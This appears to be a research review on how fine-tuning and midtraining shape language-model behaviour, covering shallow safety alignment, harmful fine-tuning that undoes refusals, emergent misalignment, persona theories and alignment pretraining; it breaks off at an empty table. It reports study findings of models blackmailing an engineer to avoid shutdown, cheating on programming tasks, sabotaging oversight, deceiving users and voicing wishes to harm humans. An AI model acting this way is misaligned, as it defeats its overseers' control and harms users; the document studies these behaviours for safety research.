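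*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, provides some evidence from much larger models. The researchers applied Gemini's supervised fine-tuning data to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining. They then compared these with the released models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two kinds of model behaved "remarkably similar[ly]" in tests covering harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, ethical dilemmas, cheating on programming tasks, and 50,000 real user prompts.

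The researchers had not expected this and warn against assuming it holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini. The comparison also doesn't separate the contribution of pretraining from that of supervised fine-tuning. A follow-up from the same team, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, suggests that separating them will be hard. Deleting the fine-tuning examples that display an unwanted trait is often a surprisingly poor way to remove it. Either the trait comes from somewhere else, such as pretraining, or examples that don't visibly display it can still pass it on.

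### Where the change is located

If fine-tuning changes stances but adds little information, it should leave most of the pretrained network unchanged. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base models with their fine-tuned versions layer by layer. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment, compares which texts two networks represent as similar, with 1 meaning a complete match. For OLMo 2 32B, the score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer.

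This matters for reward models, whose scores for unjudged answers depend on these similarities. Supervised fine-tuning evidently leaves most of that structure intact, although it changes most in the last layer, which a reward model computes its scores from. The layers that change most aren't necessarily the best ones to train. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the middle layers, OLMo 2 7B scored 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% when they applied the same kind of training to all layers.

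The effects of safety training may also be concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then took harmful answers to the same requests and measured, token by token, how far the chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's. The divergence was much greater over the first few tokens than later, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

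The base model could already continue a refusal once one had begun. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A model can learn from pretraining alone that text beginning with a refusal usually continues as one. If a fine-tuned model's answer doesn't open with a refusal, its later predictions are close to the base model's, and the chance of a harmful answer rises from near zero to over 50%.

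Qi and colleagues trace this to a gap in the training data. People who write example answers do not start to help with a harmful request and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and once it reliably refuses in the first few words, it almost never produces an answer that begins by helping. The reward model therefore has no such answers to penalise, and the base model's prior over how they continue remains.

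Qi and colleagues narrowed this gap by adding training examples in which a response starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. The models' predictions then changed at later positions too, and the models often held up better against attempts to get around their training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow alignment as the normal pattern, but trains models to assess a request before deciding how to respond, which spreads the change across the whole assessment. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary for better defences but not sufficient.

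There are two reasons not to read too much into the word "shallow". First, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into answers, and found that the model's internal states distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer goes on. The model can evidently still represent the harm well after its word choices stop reflecting it. Second, refusals are unusual because the first few words determine whether the model complies. A view on immigration can emerge over several paragraphs, and Qi and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning's effect on such views is also concentrated in the first few words.

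### How easily further training undoes the change

A change concentrated in a few tokens should be easy to reverse, and this one was. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Six updates to the weights raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. Earlier work had found that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals.

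Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a more general explanation. They argue that models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to return to the distribution they learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing its training data, and predicts that a little further training disturbs the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

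amount of data × change in divergence from that data ≈ the same for every dataset.

The paper compares this to springs in series, where the stiff spring stretches less than the soft one. Olmo 3, for example, had roughly 130 times as much pretraining text as post-training text. If further training worsened its fit to the pretraining text by 0.001, the formula would predict that its fit to the post-training text would worsen by about 0.13.

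The theorem's assumptions differ greatly from real practice. It describes a model fitted to all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them in sequence, and the order of the datasets may matter as much as their size. It also assumes that answers follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the theory's main limitation.

Their first experiment tests "resistance", the claim that moving away from the pretrained model is harder than moving back. They divided a fine-tuning run into three parts, saved the model after each, and collected each saved model's answers. Then they trained earlier models on later models' answers (forward) and later models on earlier models' answers (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets, by between 0.0002 and about 0.1.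 That is consistent with resistance, but a lower loss could also mean that the earlier models' answers were more predictable. None of the comparisons went all the way back to the base model.

The second experiment tests "rebound". Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of one behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. Models trained on more examples of the first behaviour showed it more strongly at first, but lost it faster before the decline slowed. Rebound was stronger in larger models, and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text (3 trillion tokens versus 2 trillion).

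Ji and colleagues interpret the slowdown as the model approaching its pretrained distribution. However, the second batch of examples directly taught the opposite behaviour, so training on those examples may be enough to explain the models' shift towards it.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a reason to prefer that second reading. They derive how the probability of an "aligned" answer, under whatever standard one chooses, changes with each small step of supervised fine-tuning. The change has two parts. A driving force comes from the new examples, and a rebound force depends only on the model's current probabilities. In the simplest case, where training on one token does not affect the scores of others, the rebound force at a given position is

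−a × (narrowness of the aligned options) + (1 − a) × (narrowness of the other options).

Here a is the current probability of an aligned answer. Narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities within each group, or the chance that two random draws from the group are the same. Suppose a is 0.9, the aligned probability is split evenly between two tokens, and the rest is split evenly among ten. The force is −0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.44, which pushes the model away from alignment. If the aligned probability is split evenly among ten tokens instead, the force is only −0.08. A model that always refuses with the same two phrases should therefore be easier to push out of alignment than one that refuses in many ways. Consistent with this, less varied fine-tuning data was associated with stronger rebound in the researchers' experiments.

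The formula is symmetrical. If a is 0.1 and the misaligned options are the narrow ones, the force is +0.44, and the model becomes easier to push back towards alignment. On this account, rebound acts on any strong and narrow tendency, whichever stage of training produced it, so the pretrained distribution has no special status. The derivation covers only small steps and assumes that the way training on one example affects the network's output on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

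Huang and colleagues also aligned models, undid the alignment with further training, and then trained them on the alignment data again. The models relearned the behaviour much faster than they had first learned it, which the researchers call a rehearsal priming effect. This held for safety training, for positive and negative sentiment, and for models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. The first round of training had changed which aligned answers the model favoured, and that change persisted even after the model gave aligned answers less often. A model can therefore behave much as it did before alignment and still differ from the pretrained model in how it responds to further feedback.

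## How training examples are read as evidence about a character

Some of the models that Huang and colleagues retrained had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already been through post-training, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. When the researchers asked the model about unrelated matters, its answers sometimes expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world.

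In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later measured how often this happens. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. After training on good advice in the same fields, no model gave more than one misaligned answer in 240. Eight questions and one AI judge give only a rough estimate of the rate, and critics have called this standard test unrealistic, but neither problem would easily explain so large a difference.

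In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers produced the same effect in GPT-4o by training it on bad advice about health, law, careers or car maintenance. None of the car maintenance examples involved crime, but the model trained on them proposed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly.

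### Characters as hypotheses

According to the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, an AI model learns which traits tend to go together by imitating many characters in pretraining. In this account, each fine-tuning example raises the weight of characters who would give that answer to that prompt and lowers the weight of those who would not. When a prompt arrives that no example covered, the AI model answers as the favoured characters would, so their other traits determine what it writes.

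Marks and colleagues do not claim that the idea is new. In 2022, Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus both described language models as simulators of many characters. Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, developed the idea in the 2025 essay "the void".

The update works like the one for beginners and experts, with characters in place of users. This table applies it to a single training example, in which the Assistant completes some code and adds a security flaw without mentioning it. The numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured them in a real model.

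| Character | Weight before | Chance of adding the flaw unasked | Weight after | Chance of adding it on request | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful professional | 90% | 1% | 22.5% | 90% | 90% |
| Careless novice | 8% | 20% | 40% | 90% | 8% |
| Saboteur | 2% | 75% | 37.5% | 90% | 2% |

For the unrequested flaw, multiplying each weight by its matching chance gives 0.009, 0.016 and 0.015, and dividing these by their total of 0.04 gives the new weights. Suppose the saboteur gives a hostile answer to half of all unrelated questions and the other two never do. After one example about code, the rate of hostile answers rises from 1% to about 19%. The correlated weights produced the same kind of jump for accuracy and deference.

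A second example like this would raise the saboteur's weight to 77%. Real fine-tuning changes a model much more gradually, and Marks and colleagues consider the claim that fine-tuning is literally Bayesian conditioning "somewhat too strong" for the evidence.

The account also applies to ordinary preference data. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. When a user asks about them, the assistant could reply "I don't know" or "I can't say". Both replies keep the secret, so an annotator who checks only for secrecy has no reason to prefer either. But "I don't know" is a lie, and Marks and colleagues predict that rewarding it would favour characters who are more willing to lie about other things.

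### Examples that harm nobody

If the account is right, training should shift any trait that goes with the demonstrated one, harmful or not. Marks and colleagues cite a second study by Betley's group, in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then behaved in other ways as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For instance, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. People who used those bird names are more likely to have lived then, and the model evidently learned that association from old texts.

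Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. These preferences are not malicious, but the model became misaligned on unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. The unusual tastes may have had it because people who write that they hold such tastes are often being provocative, though the experiment does not establish this.

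### When the user asks for the flaw

The last two columns of the table show what should happen if the user explicitly asks for insecure code, perhaps for a security class. All three characters would then provide it equally often, so the example is not evidence of which character the Assistant is.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues found that training on secure code did not cause broad misalignment, and neither did training on insecure code that the prompts framed as educational. The educational examples still contained security flaws, but the prompts gave an innocent reason for them.

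Tan and colleagues turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting. The developer asks for the unwanted trait in the training prompts, then removes that request when the model goes into use. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by three datasets, including the one about artistic tastes, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. But in the insecure-code experiment, a similar instruction that described writing code without mentioning errors gave no protection.

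Tan and colleagues suggest an explanation that does not depend on characters. If the prompt already makes an answer likely, training has little left to correct, so it puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. They support this by showing that inoculation also works for simple formatting features. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered ordinary questions in English, often in capitals.

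The two explanations make similar predictions because an instruction usually makes an answer both less surprising and less revealing about the character. Their predictions would differ for an answer that is equally surprising from every character. On Tan's account, training on that answer should change the model a good deal, even though it would not make any particular character more likely.

A toy experiment in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), supports the view that the prompt works by drawing out the trait. In that experiment, how strongly a prompt drew out the trait before training predicted the effect of training with it. But inoculation does not remove the unwanted behaviour completely. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment in models inoculated against it by telling them "You write insecure code", an instruction with no mention of malice.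 They cannot fully explain this.

### Features shared with fictional characters

The table treats characters as hypotheses that exist before fine-tuning. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for these characters inside models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text.

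Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity while it read pretraining text, then compared the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Of 2.1 million features, they picked out ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several others respond to sarcasm, including in fan fiction.

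The ordinary Assistant also draws on features of this kind. Marks and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers activated features that respond to sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm in human writing, and the Assistant then showed those behaviours. Other researchers found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from less Assistant-like characters. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people.

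Two further studies trace such representations to pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined 17 copies of Olmo 3 saved during pretraining and found that directions for traits such as "evil" form early and still steer the finished assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that the emotional content of a text is as easy to read from the internal states of base models as from those of instruction-tuned models. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make inheritance look more common than it is.

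Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features linked to misalignment, to find what kind of text may have produced these features. Many of the documents were about villains, domination and abuse, and they came largely from blogs, opinion posts and fan pages about fictional characters. The search used Olmo's open corpus because the four models' pretraining data is not public. Also, a strong response to a document does not prove that similar documents created the feature.

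Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, even when the researchers cleaned up the text and presented it as the assistant's answer to a question. The misalignment rate stayed below 5%, and many answers became incoherent. The rate reached 10.4% in Gemma 3 27B after fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the documents as inspiration, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents.

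Vetter and colleagues suggest that the villain already exists in the pretrained model and that fine-tuning attaches it to the Assistant's role, which fits the persona selection model. A harmful reply to a user is much stronger evidence about the Assistant than an essay about a villain is. But the new answers were also machine-written, unlike the originals, so the experiment could not separate the effect of wording from that of format.

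### Losing earlier training

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that narrow fine-tuning might instead damage what a model learned in post-training and let older tendencies return. The model would not need to infer anything about a character. This explanation also fits the evidence that a few updates can undo a model's refusals.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report evidence that favours this explanation in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They fine-tuned models on either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted human-written answers to chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site. Both sets caused broad misalignment, although the lowest-voted answers caused more. People who give excellent chemistry answers are presumably no more malicious than average, so the persona selection model does not obviously predict any misalignment from the highest-voted set.

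Other results are hard to explain by the loss of safety training alone. The bird-name result, for example, doesn't involve safety. Wang and colleagues also repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the standard version, even though it had much less safety training to lose.

The fine-tuned model evidently keeps something of the base model, but fine-tuning does not simply bring the base model back. If it did, the two should also do well and badly on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues compared the two models' harmlessness scores question by question, using 1,414 everyday questions and 320 designed to test for harm. The average correlation was about 0.3 on each set. Squared, that means the base model's scores accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in the fine-tuned model's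 scores. The average scores usually differed too.

Both processes may well operate together, since a few examples can weaken the current Assistant while their content influences which character replaces it. Recovery is quick in either case. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and reduced its misalignment to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. When they instead used a similar number of examples of good health advice, a subject unrelated to the original training, misalignment fell to 0.5%.

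### Behaviour outside any character

Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities for how much an assistant's character explains its behaviour. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, the network has alien goals and only pretends to be the Assistant.

An intermediate case is a system that pursues an aim by switching characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and a developer trains it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer as Bob whenever the Olympics come up and as Alice otherwise. Neither character would be lying, but the system as a whole would deceive the user, and studying Alice and Bob separately would not reveal the deception.

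In one of their own experiments, Marks and colleagues found that the Assistant's preferences affected text that was not in its voice. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip that would decide the model's task. Heads would mean a probability puzzle, and tails would mean writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The model completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Fine-tuning had therefore done more than select a character for the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, but they accept that the result could also be explained by the network itself having preferences.

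Heavy reinforcement learning could weaken the account further. Networks that learn chess or Go from scratch become very good at pursuing a goal without any human text to draw characters from. The more developers train language models with reinforcement learning, the more behaviour the models could acquire that did not come from any character in the corpus. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the persona selection model becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they present this only as an impression.

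In experiments with smaller amounts of reinforcement learning, models still show signs of characters. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to "AntiGPT". A model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it did not become broadly misaligned on their main test. Each run used a narrow set of tasks, so these experiments don't show what long and varied reinforcement learning does.

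### Prediction or description afterwards

The theory can explain almost any result if people choose its characters after seeing the results. Most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm. If the table had started with 30% careless novices and 0.1% saboteurs, the saboteur's weight after one example would have been only 1.1%, and finding no emergent misalignment would have seemed to support the theory. The saboteur's weight still rises elevenfold, so the theory predicts the direction of the change, but the size of the change depends on weights that nobody has measured.

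The explanation of mixed datasets is flexible in the same way. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 75% of the code examples were insecure, but not when 25% were. This fits the table, where a careless novice who adds a flaw one time in five best explains the 25% dataset and a saboteur best explains the 75% dataset. But for health advice, 25% bad examples were enough, and to account for this we have to assume that bad health advice looks more deliberate than bad code.

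More convincing tests start from a measurement made before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues compared scores and also recorded the internal activity of base and instruction-tuned models as they read each question. This activity alone predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores after narrow fine-tuning. The starting model therefore influences which questions the fine-tuned model will answer badly, but the training data matters too, since different datasets produced different patterns from the same model.

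In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) tested whether a base model already represents the traits that an assistant displays. Amram told Olmo 3 7B Instruct that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully, collected its advice on everyday dilemmas, and removed answers that revealed the secret. The base model then calculated how probable each remaining answer would be from an assistant with that secret and from an ordinary one. Bayes' rule uses the ratio of these two probabilities as evidence.

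When the evidence from 30 answers was combined, the base model ranked a set from the secretly harmful assistant above a set from an ordinary one 94% of the time, against 50% by chance. GPT-4.1, asked directly which assistant had written the answers, scored 48%. A base model from the Qwen family reached 82%, which suggests that different companies' pretraining teaches some of the same associations. The result supports the first step of the persona selection model. It does not test the second, because the secret came from a prompt rather than fine-tuning, and both base models had only about 7 billion parameters.

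How far a trained behaviour spreads also depends on the character that the training prompt evokes. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models on behaviours such as flattery and constant mentions of goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its default persona. The greater the distance, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Models trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned them almost everywhere.

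The researchers then changed the distance directly. After they trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would by default, flattery learned under that prompt spread much more widely. This is better evidence than the correlation alone because they changed the supposed cause and the outcome changed as predicted.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five instruction-tuned models on bad advice about one subject and measured how often they gave bad advice about others. After a standard rescaling of the percentages, the rate on a second subject rose in a nearly straight line with the rate on the first, and models from different families fell close to the same line. Lines fitted to four models predicted the fifth model's results fairly well for unsafe advice (a median R² of 0.67, where 1 would be perfect) and very well for sycophancy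 (0.94).

Under the persona selection model, we would expect some spread of this kind, but the slope of the line has to come from earlier experiments. The slope for unsafe advice also depends on which part of the network the developer trains. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained on bad medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 if they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 if they trained only the last three. The examples, and so the evidence about the Assistant's character, were the same in both cases.

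## Changing the prior with documents added before fine-tuning

If the effect of a training example depends on which characters a model has already learned, a developer can try to change those characters before fine-tuning. Feedback will never cover every situation, so the developer hopes to improve the model's assumptions in situations without feedback.

Anthropic's researchers came to this idea after tests built around fictional dilemmas, in which Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether safety training had accidentally encouraged this, whether other training had generalised badly, or whether safety training had a gap. They now largely blame the gap. The great majority of the safety data was ordinary chat, while the test had the model acting on its own with software tools.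 They suggest that in situations the safety data don't cover, the model falls back on its pretrained prior and treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

A developer can add documents throughout pretraining or in a separate stage after it, called midtraining. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised data than pretraining and more data than post-training.

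### Feedback during pretraining

An earlier approach put feedback into pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of text. An automatic classifier, used in place of human judges, scored every sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence according to its score. The models still learned from offensive text, but they learned to associate it with the "bad" marker. Text generated after the "good" marker had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

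They also tried ordinary pretraining with markers added only for the last half or the last tenth of the data. Neither version did as well as using markers throughout. In a parallel experiment on leaking personal information, the score was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the last half and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. The models that got feedback late also got less of it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

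This method requires scoring every sentence in the corpus. Later researchers have mostly left the existing text unchanged and added new documents.

### Pretraining on text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's behaviour as an AI assistant depends on what it has read about AIs. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on another 50 billion. One had the ordinary corpus, and a second had the corpus after a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two had the ordinary corpus plus about 1% machine-written documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. These documents were written as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science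 fiction, and they included the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative.

The test consists of 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor. It can give the successor the developers' goals, or make the successor loyal to the model's own values while appearing to comply. The misalignment score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model picks the bad action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt that include both orders of the options. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 scenarios based on articles, the researchers generated roughly 2,800 documents of each kind about AIs in similar situations. They generated none for the 1,503 scenarios based on textbooks.

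Every model then went through the same fine-tuning, first on 2.15 million supervised conversations and then with DPO on 270,000 pairs. In further runs, the researchers added documents only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage at the end of it, using about a tenth as much synthetic text.

| Text about AI | Article scenarios, base model | Article scenarios, fine-tuned | Textbook scenarios, base model | Textbook scenarios, fine-tuned |
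|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 35% | 40% | 29% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 31% | 22% | 25% |
| Aligned AIs, throughout | 9% | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Aligned AIs, midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 4% | 22% |
| Aligned AIs, final stage only | 1% | 15% | 1% | 13% |
| Misaligned AIs, throughout | 51% | 27% | 40% | 19% |
| Misaligned AIs, midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 60% | 38% |
| Misaligned AIs, final stage only | 74% | 46% | 68% | 39% |

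The main result is the fall from 45% to 9%. A model that guessed at random would score 50%, so 45% does not indicate a strong overall preference for misbehaviour. The ordinary model may have had little preference either way, or its preferences on different scenarios may have cancelled out. The documents about aligned AIs gave it a clear preference against misbehaviour, which extended to the textbook scenarios.

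On the article scenarios, these documents put the model 36 points ahead of the ordinary one before fine-tuning and 22 points ahead afterwards, so about three fifths of the advantage remained. Documents added only in the final stage had a larger effect at first, but less than half of it remained. Fine-tuning made all three of these models slightly or substantially worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the fine-tuning data, which dealt with misuse and toxic content, and the test, which is about deception and power-seeking. The fine-tuning therefore left a gap in the area where the added documents mattered.

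The documents about misaligned AIs had a less consistent effect. When the researchers added them late, models chose badly more often, and over a third of the increase survived fine-tuning. When they added them throughout pretraining, the base model was only slightly worse than the ordinary one, and after fine-tuning it was better. Tice and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. If so, a prior can affect how well later feedback works as well as what a model does without feedback.

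### Larger models and more realistic tests

Choosing between two written options is very different from what assistants do. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the documents from "Alignment Pretraining". One copy got the aligned documents, another got the misaligned ones, and a third got neither. The researchers then trained all three to reason through mathematics, coding and related problems, with no safety training.

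On the original scenarios, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though closer together. On seven tests of chat behaviour, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one of these tests, the model trained on misaligned documents behaved better. On tests in which the models acted as agents, their average scores were statistically indistinguishable.

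OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents of either kind make alignment more salient to the model, however the AIs in them behave. This is different from training the model to predict good behaviour. The researchers tested only one type of document, and a larger quantity might have had more effect.

Anthropic's results are more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about AIs that live up to it. The stories were not specifically about blackmail. The most successful mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the researchers report that such improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. They got even better results from fine-tuning in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas and explained its reasoning. The fall in blackmail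 alone does not show whether the stories' moral mattered or only their subject. OpenAI was able to test this with its misaligned documents.

### The same demonstrations after different explanations

Documents might also change what a model learns from later examples. A model specification, or model spec, sets out how a developer wants a model to behave. Chloe Li and colleagues introduced model spec midtraining in 2026. This method trains a model first on documents that explain the values behind the desired behaviour, then on demonstrations of it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues repeated two of Li et al.'s experiments in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026).

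In the first experiment, one set of documents associated a preference for cream cheese with affordability, and another associated it with America. Two groups of models each trained on one set, then on identical demonstrations of the preference. If the documents affect how a model interprets the demonstrations, the first group should show a stronger general preference for affordability, and the second should become more pro-American.

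However, documents that praise America could make a model more pro-American without any demonstrations. To separate the two effects, Baines and colleagues also tested models that had skipped the demonstrations, and calculated

(effect of the documents with demonstrations) − (effect of the documents without them).

A positive result means the documents changed what the model learned from the demonstrations. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The largest effect for affordability was 0.20, in Mistral Nemo, and the largest for America was 0.16, in Llama. Neither model showed a significant effect for the other value. So models can generalise differently from the same demonstrations after different explanations, but at this scale the effect is small and hard to predict.

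The second experiment concerned safety, and the effect was much larger in one model. Baines and colleagues tested models that the original researchers had released. Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions as an agent 67% of the time before this training, 48% after demonstrations alone, and 3% after documents and demonstrations together. In Qwen3-32B, most of the reduction came from the demonstrations, with the rate falling from 51% to 14% after demonstrations alone and to 11% with both.

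They then trained their own versions and reversed some of the demonstrations to show the wrong behaviour. With 2% reversed, Qwen2.5's rate rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents. With 20% reversed, the rate was back to 67% even for the model trained on the documents.

### When the demonstrations fit two motives

For their main experiment, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. A dispatcher can follow a charter, which ranks crews by skill, recent workload and whose turn it is, or it can choose the cheapest crew. Both policies led to the same choice in 8,192 demonstrations, so the demonstrations, like the comparisons in the two-weight example, cannot show which motive lies behind them.

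The experiment tested GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on cases where the policies disagree. The model chose the charter's crew 37% of the time after midtraining on unrelated text, 90% after documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and 5% after documents about dispatchers who save money. The fine-tuning was identical in all three conditions, so the documents almost completely determined which policy the model followed in these cases.

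When 164 of the demonstrations (2%) were replaced with cases in which the dispatcher picked the cheapest crew over the one the charter called for, the model that had read about the charter followed it only 13% of the time. Baines and colleagues present this as a sign that midtraining is brittle, but it is also roughly what Bayes' rule prescribes. A faithful follower of the charter would never make those 164 choices, so they are strong evidence against that motive. The other 8,028 demonstrations don't favor either following the charter or picking the cheapest crew.

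The practical worry remains, because real training data contain mistakes and a developer might not notice the consequences. When Baines and colleagues questioned the two models in conversation, both knew the charter and endorsed it about equally, and the difference between them showed only in the actual assignments.

The method of fine-tuning also mattered. When a different model was fine-tuned with reinforcement learning on the ambiguous cases, the version midtrained on the charter was only 8 points more likely to follow it than the control. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew.

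### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Another experiment tested whether documents can supply rules missing from the demonstrations. This time every demonstration followed the charter, but only five of the charter's seven clauses that can decide a choice ever affected the result. The other two, a limit on voyages per week and a tie-break based on how often a crew's turn had been deferred, appeared only in the midtraining documents.

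All the models learned the five demonstrated clauses, with or without midtraining on documents about the charter. On the two undemonstrated clauses, midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following the charter from 19% to 53%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. A company that relied on the documents to cover an undemonstrated rule would still see it broken about half the time at best.

Many of the documents contained worked examples, such as a memo that compares four crews' records and names the one the clause selects. Baines and colleagues removed the worked examples for the two undemonstrated clauses and substituted the same amount of general description. They report that the gain from midtraining was "reduced by a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, which could mean either the share lost or the share left:

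| Model | Gain with worked examples | Gain without them, if the factor is the share lost | Gain without them, if it is the share left |
|---|---|---|---|
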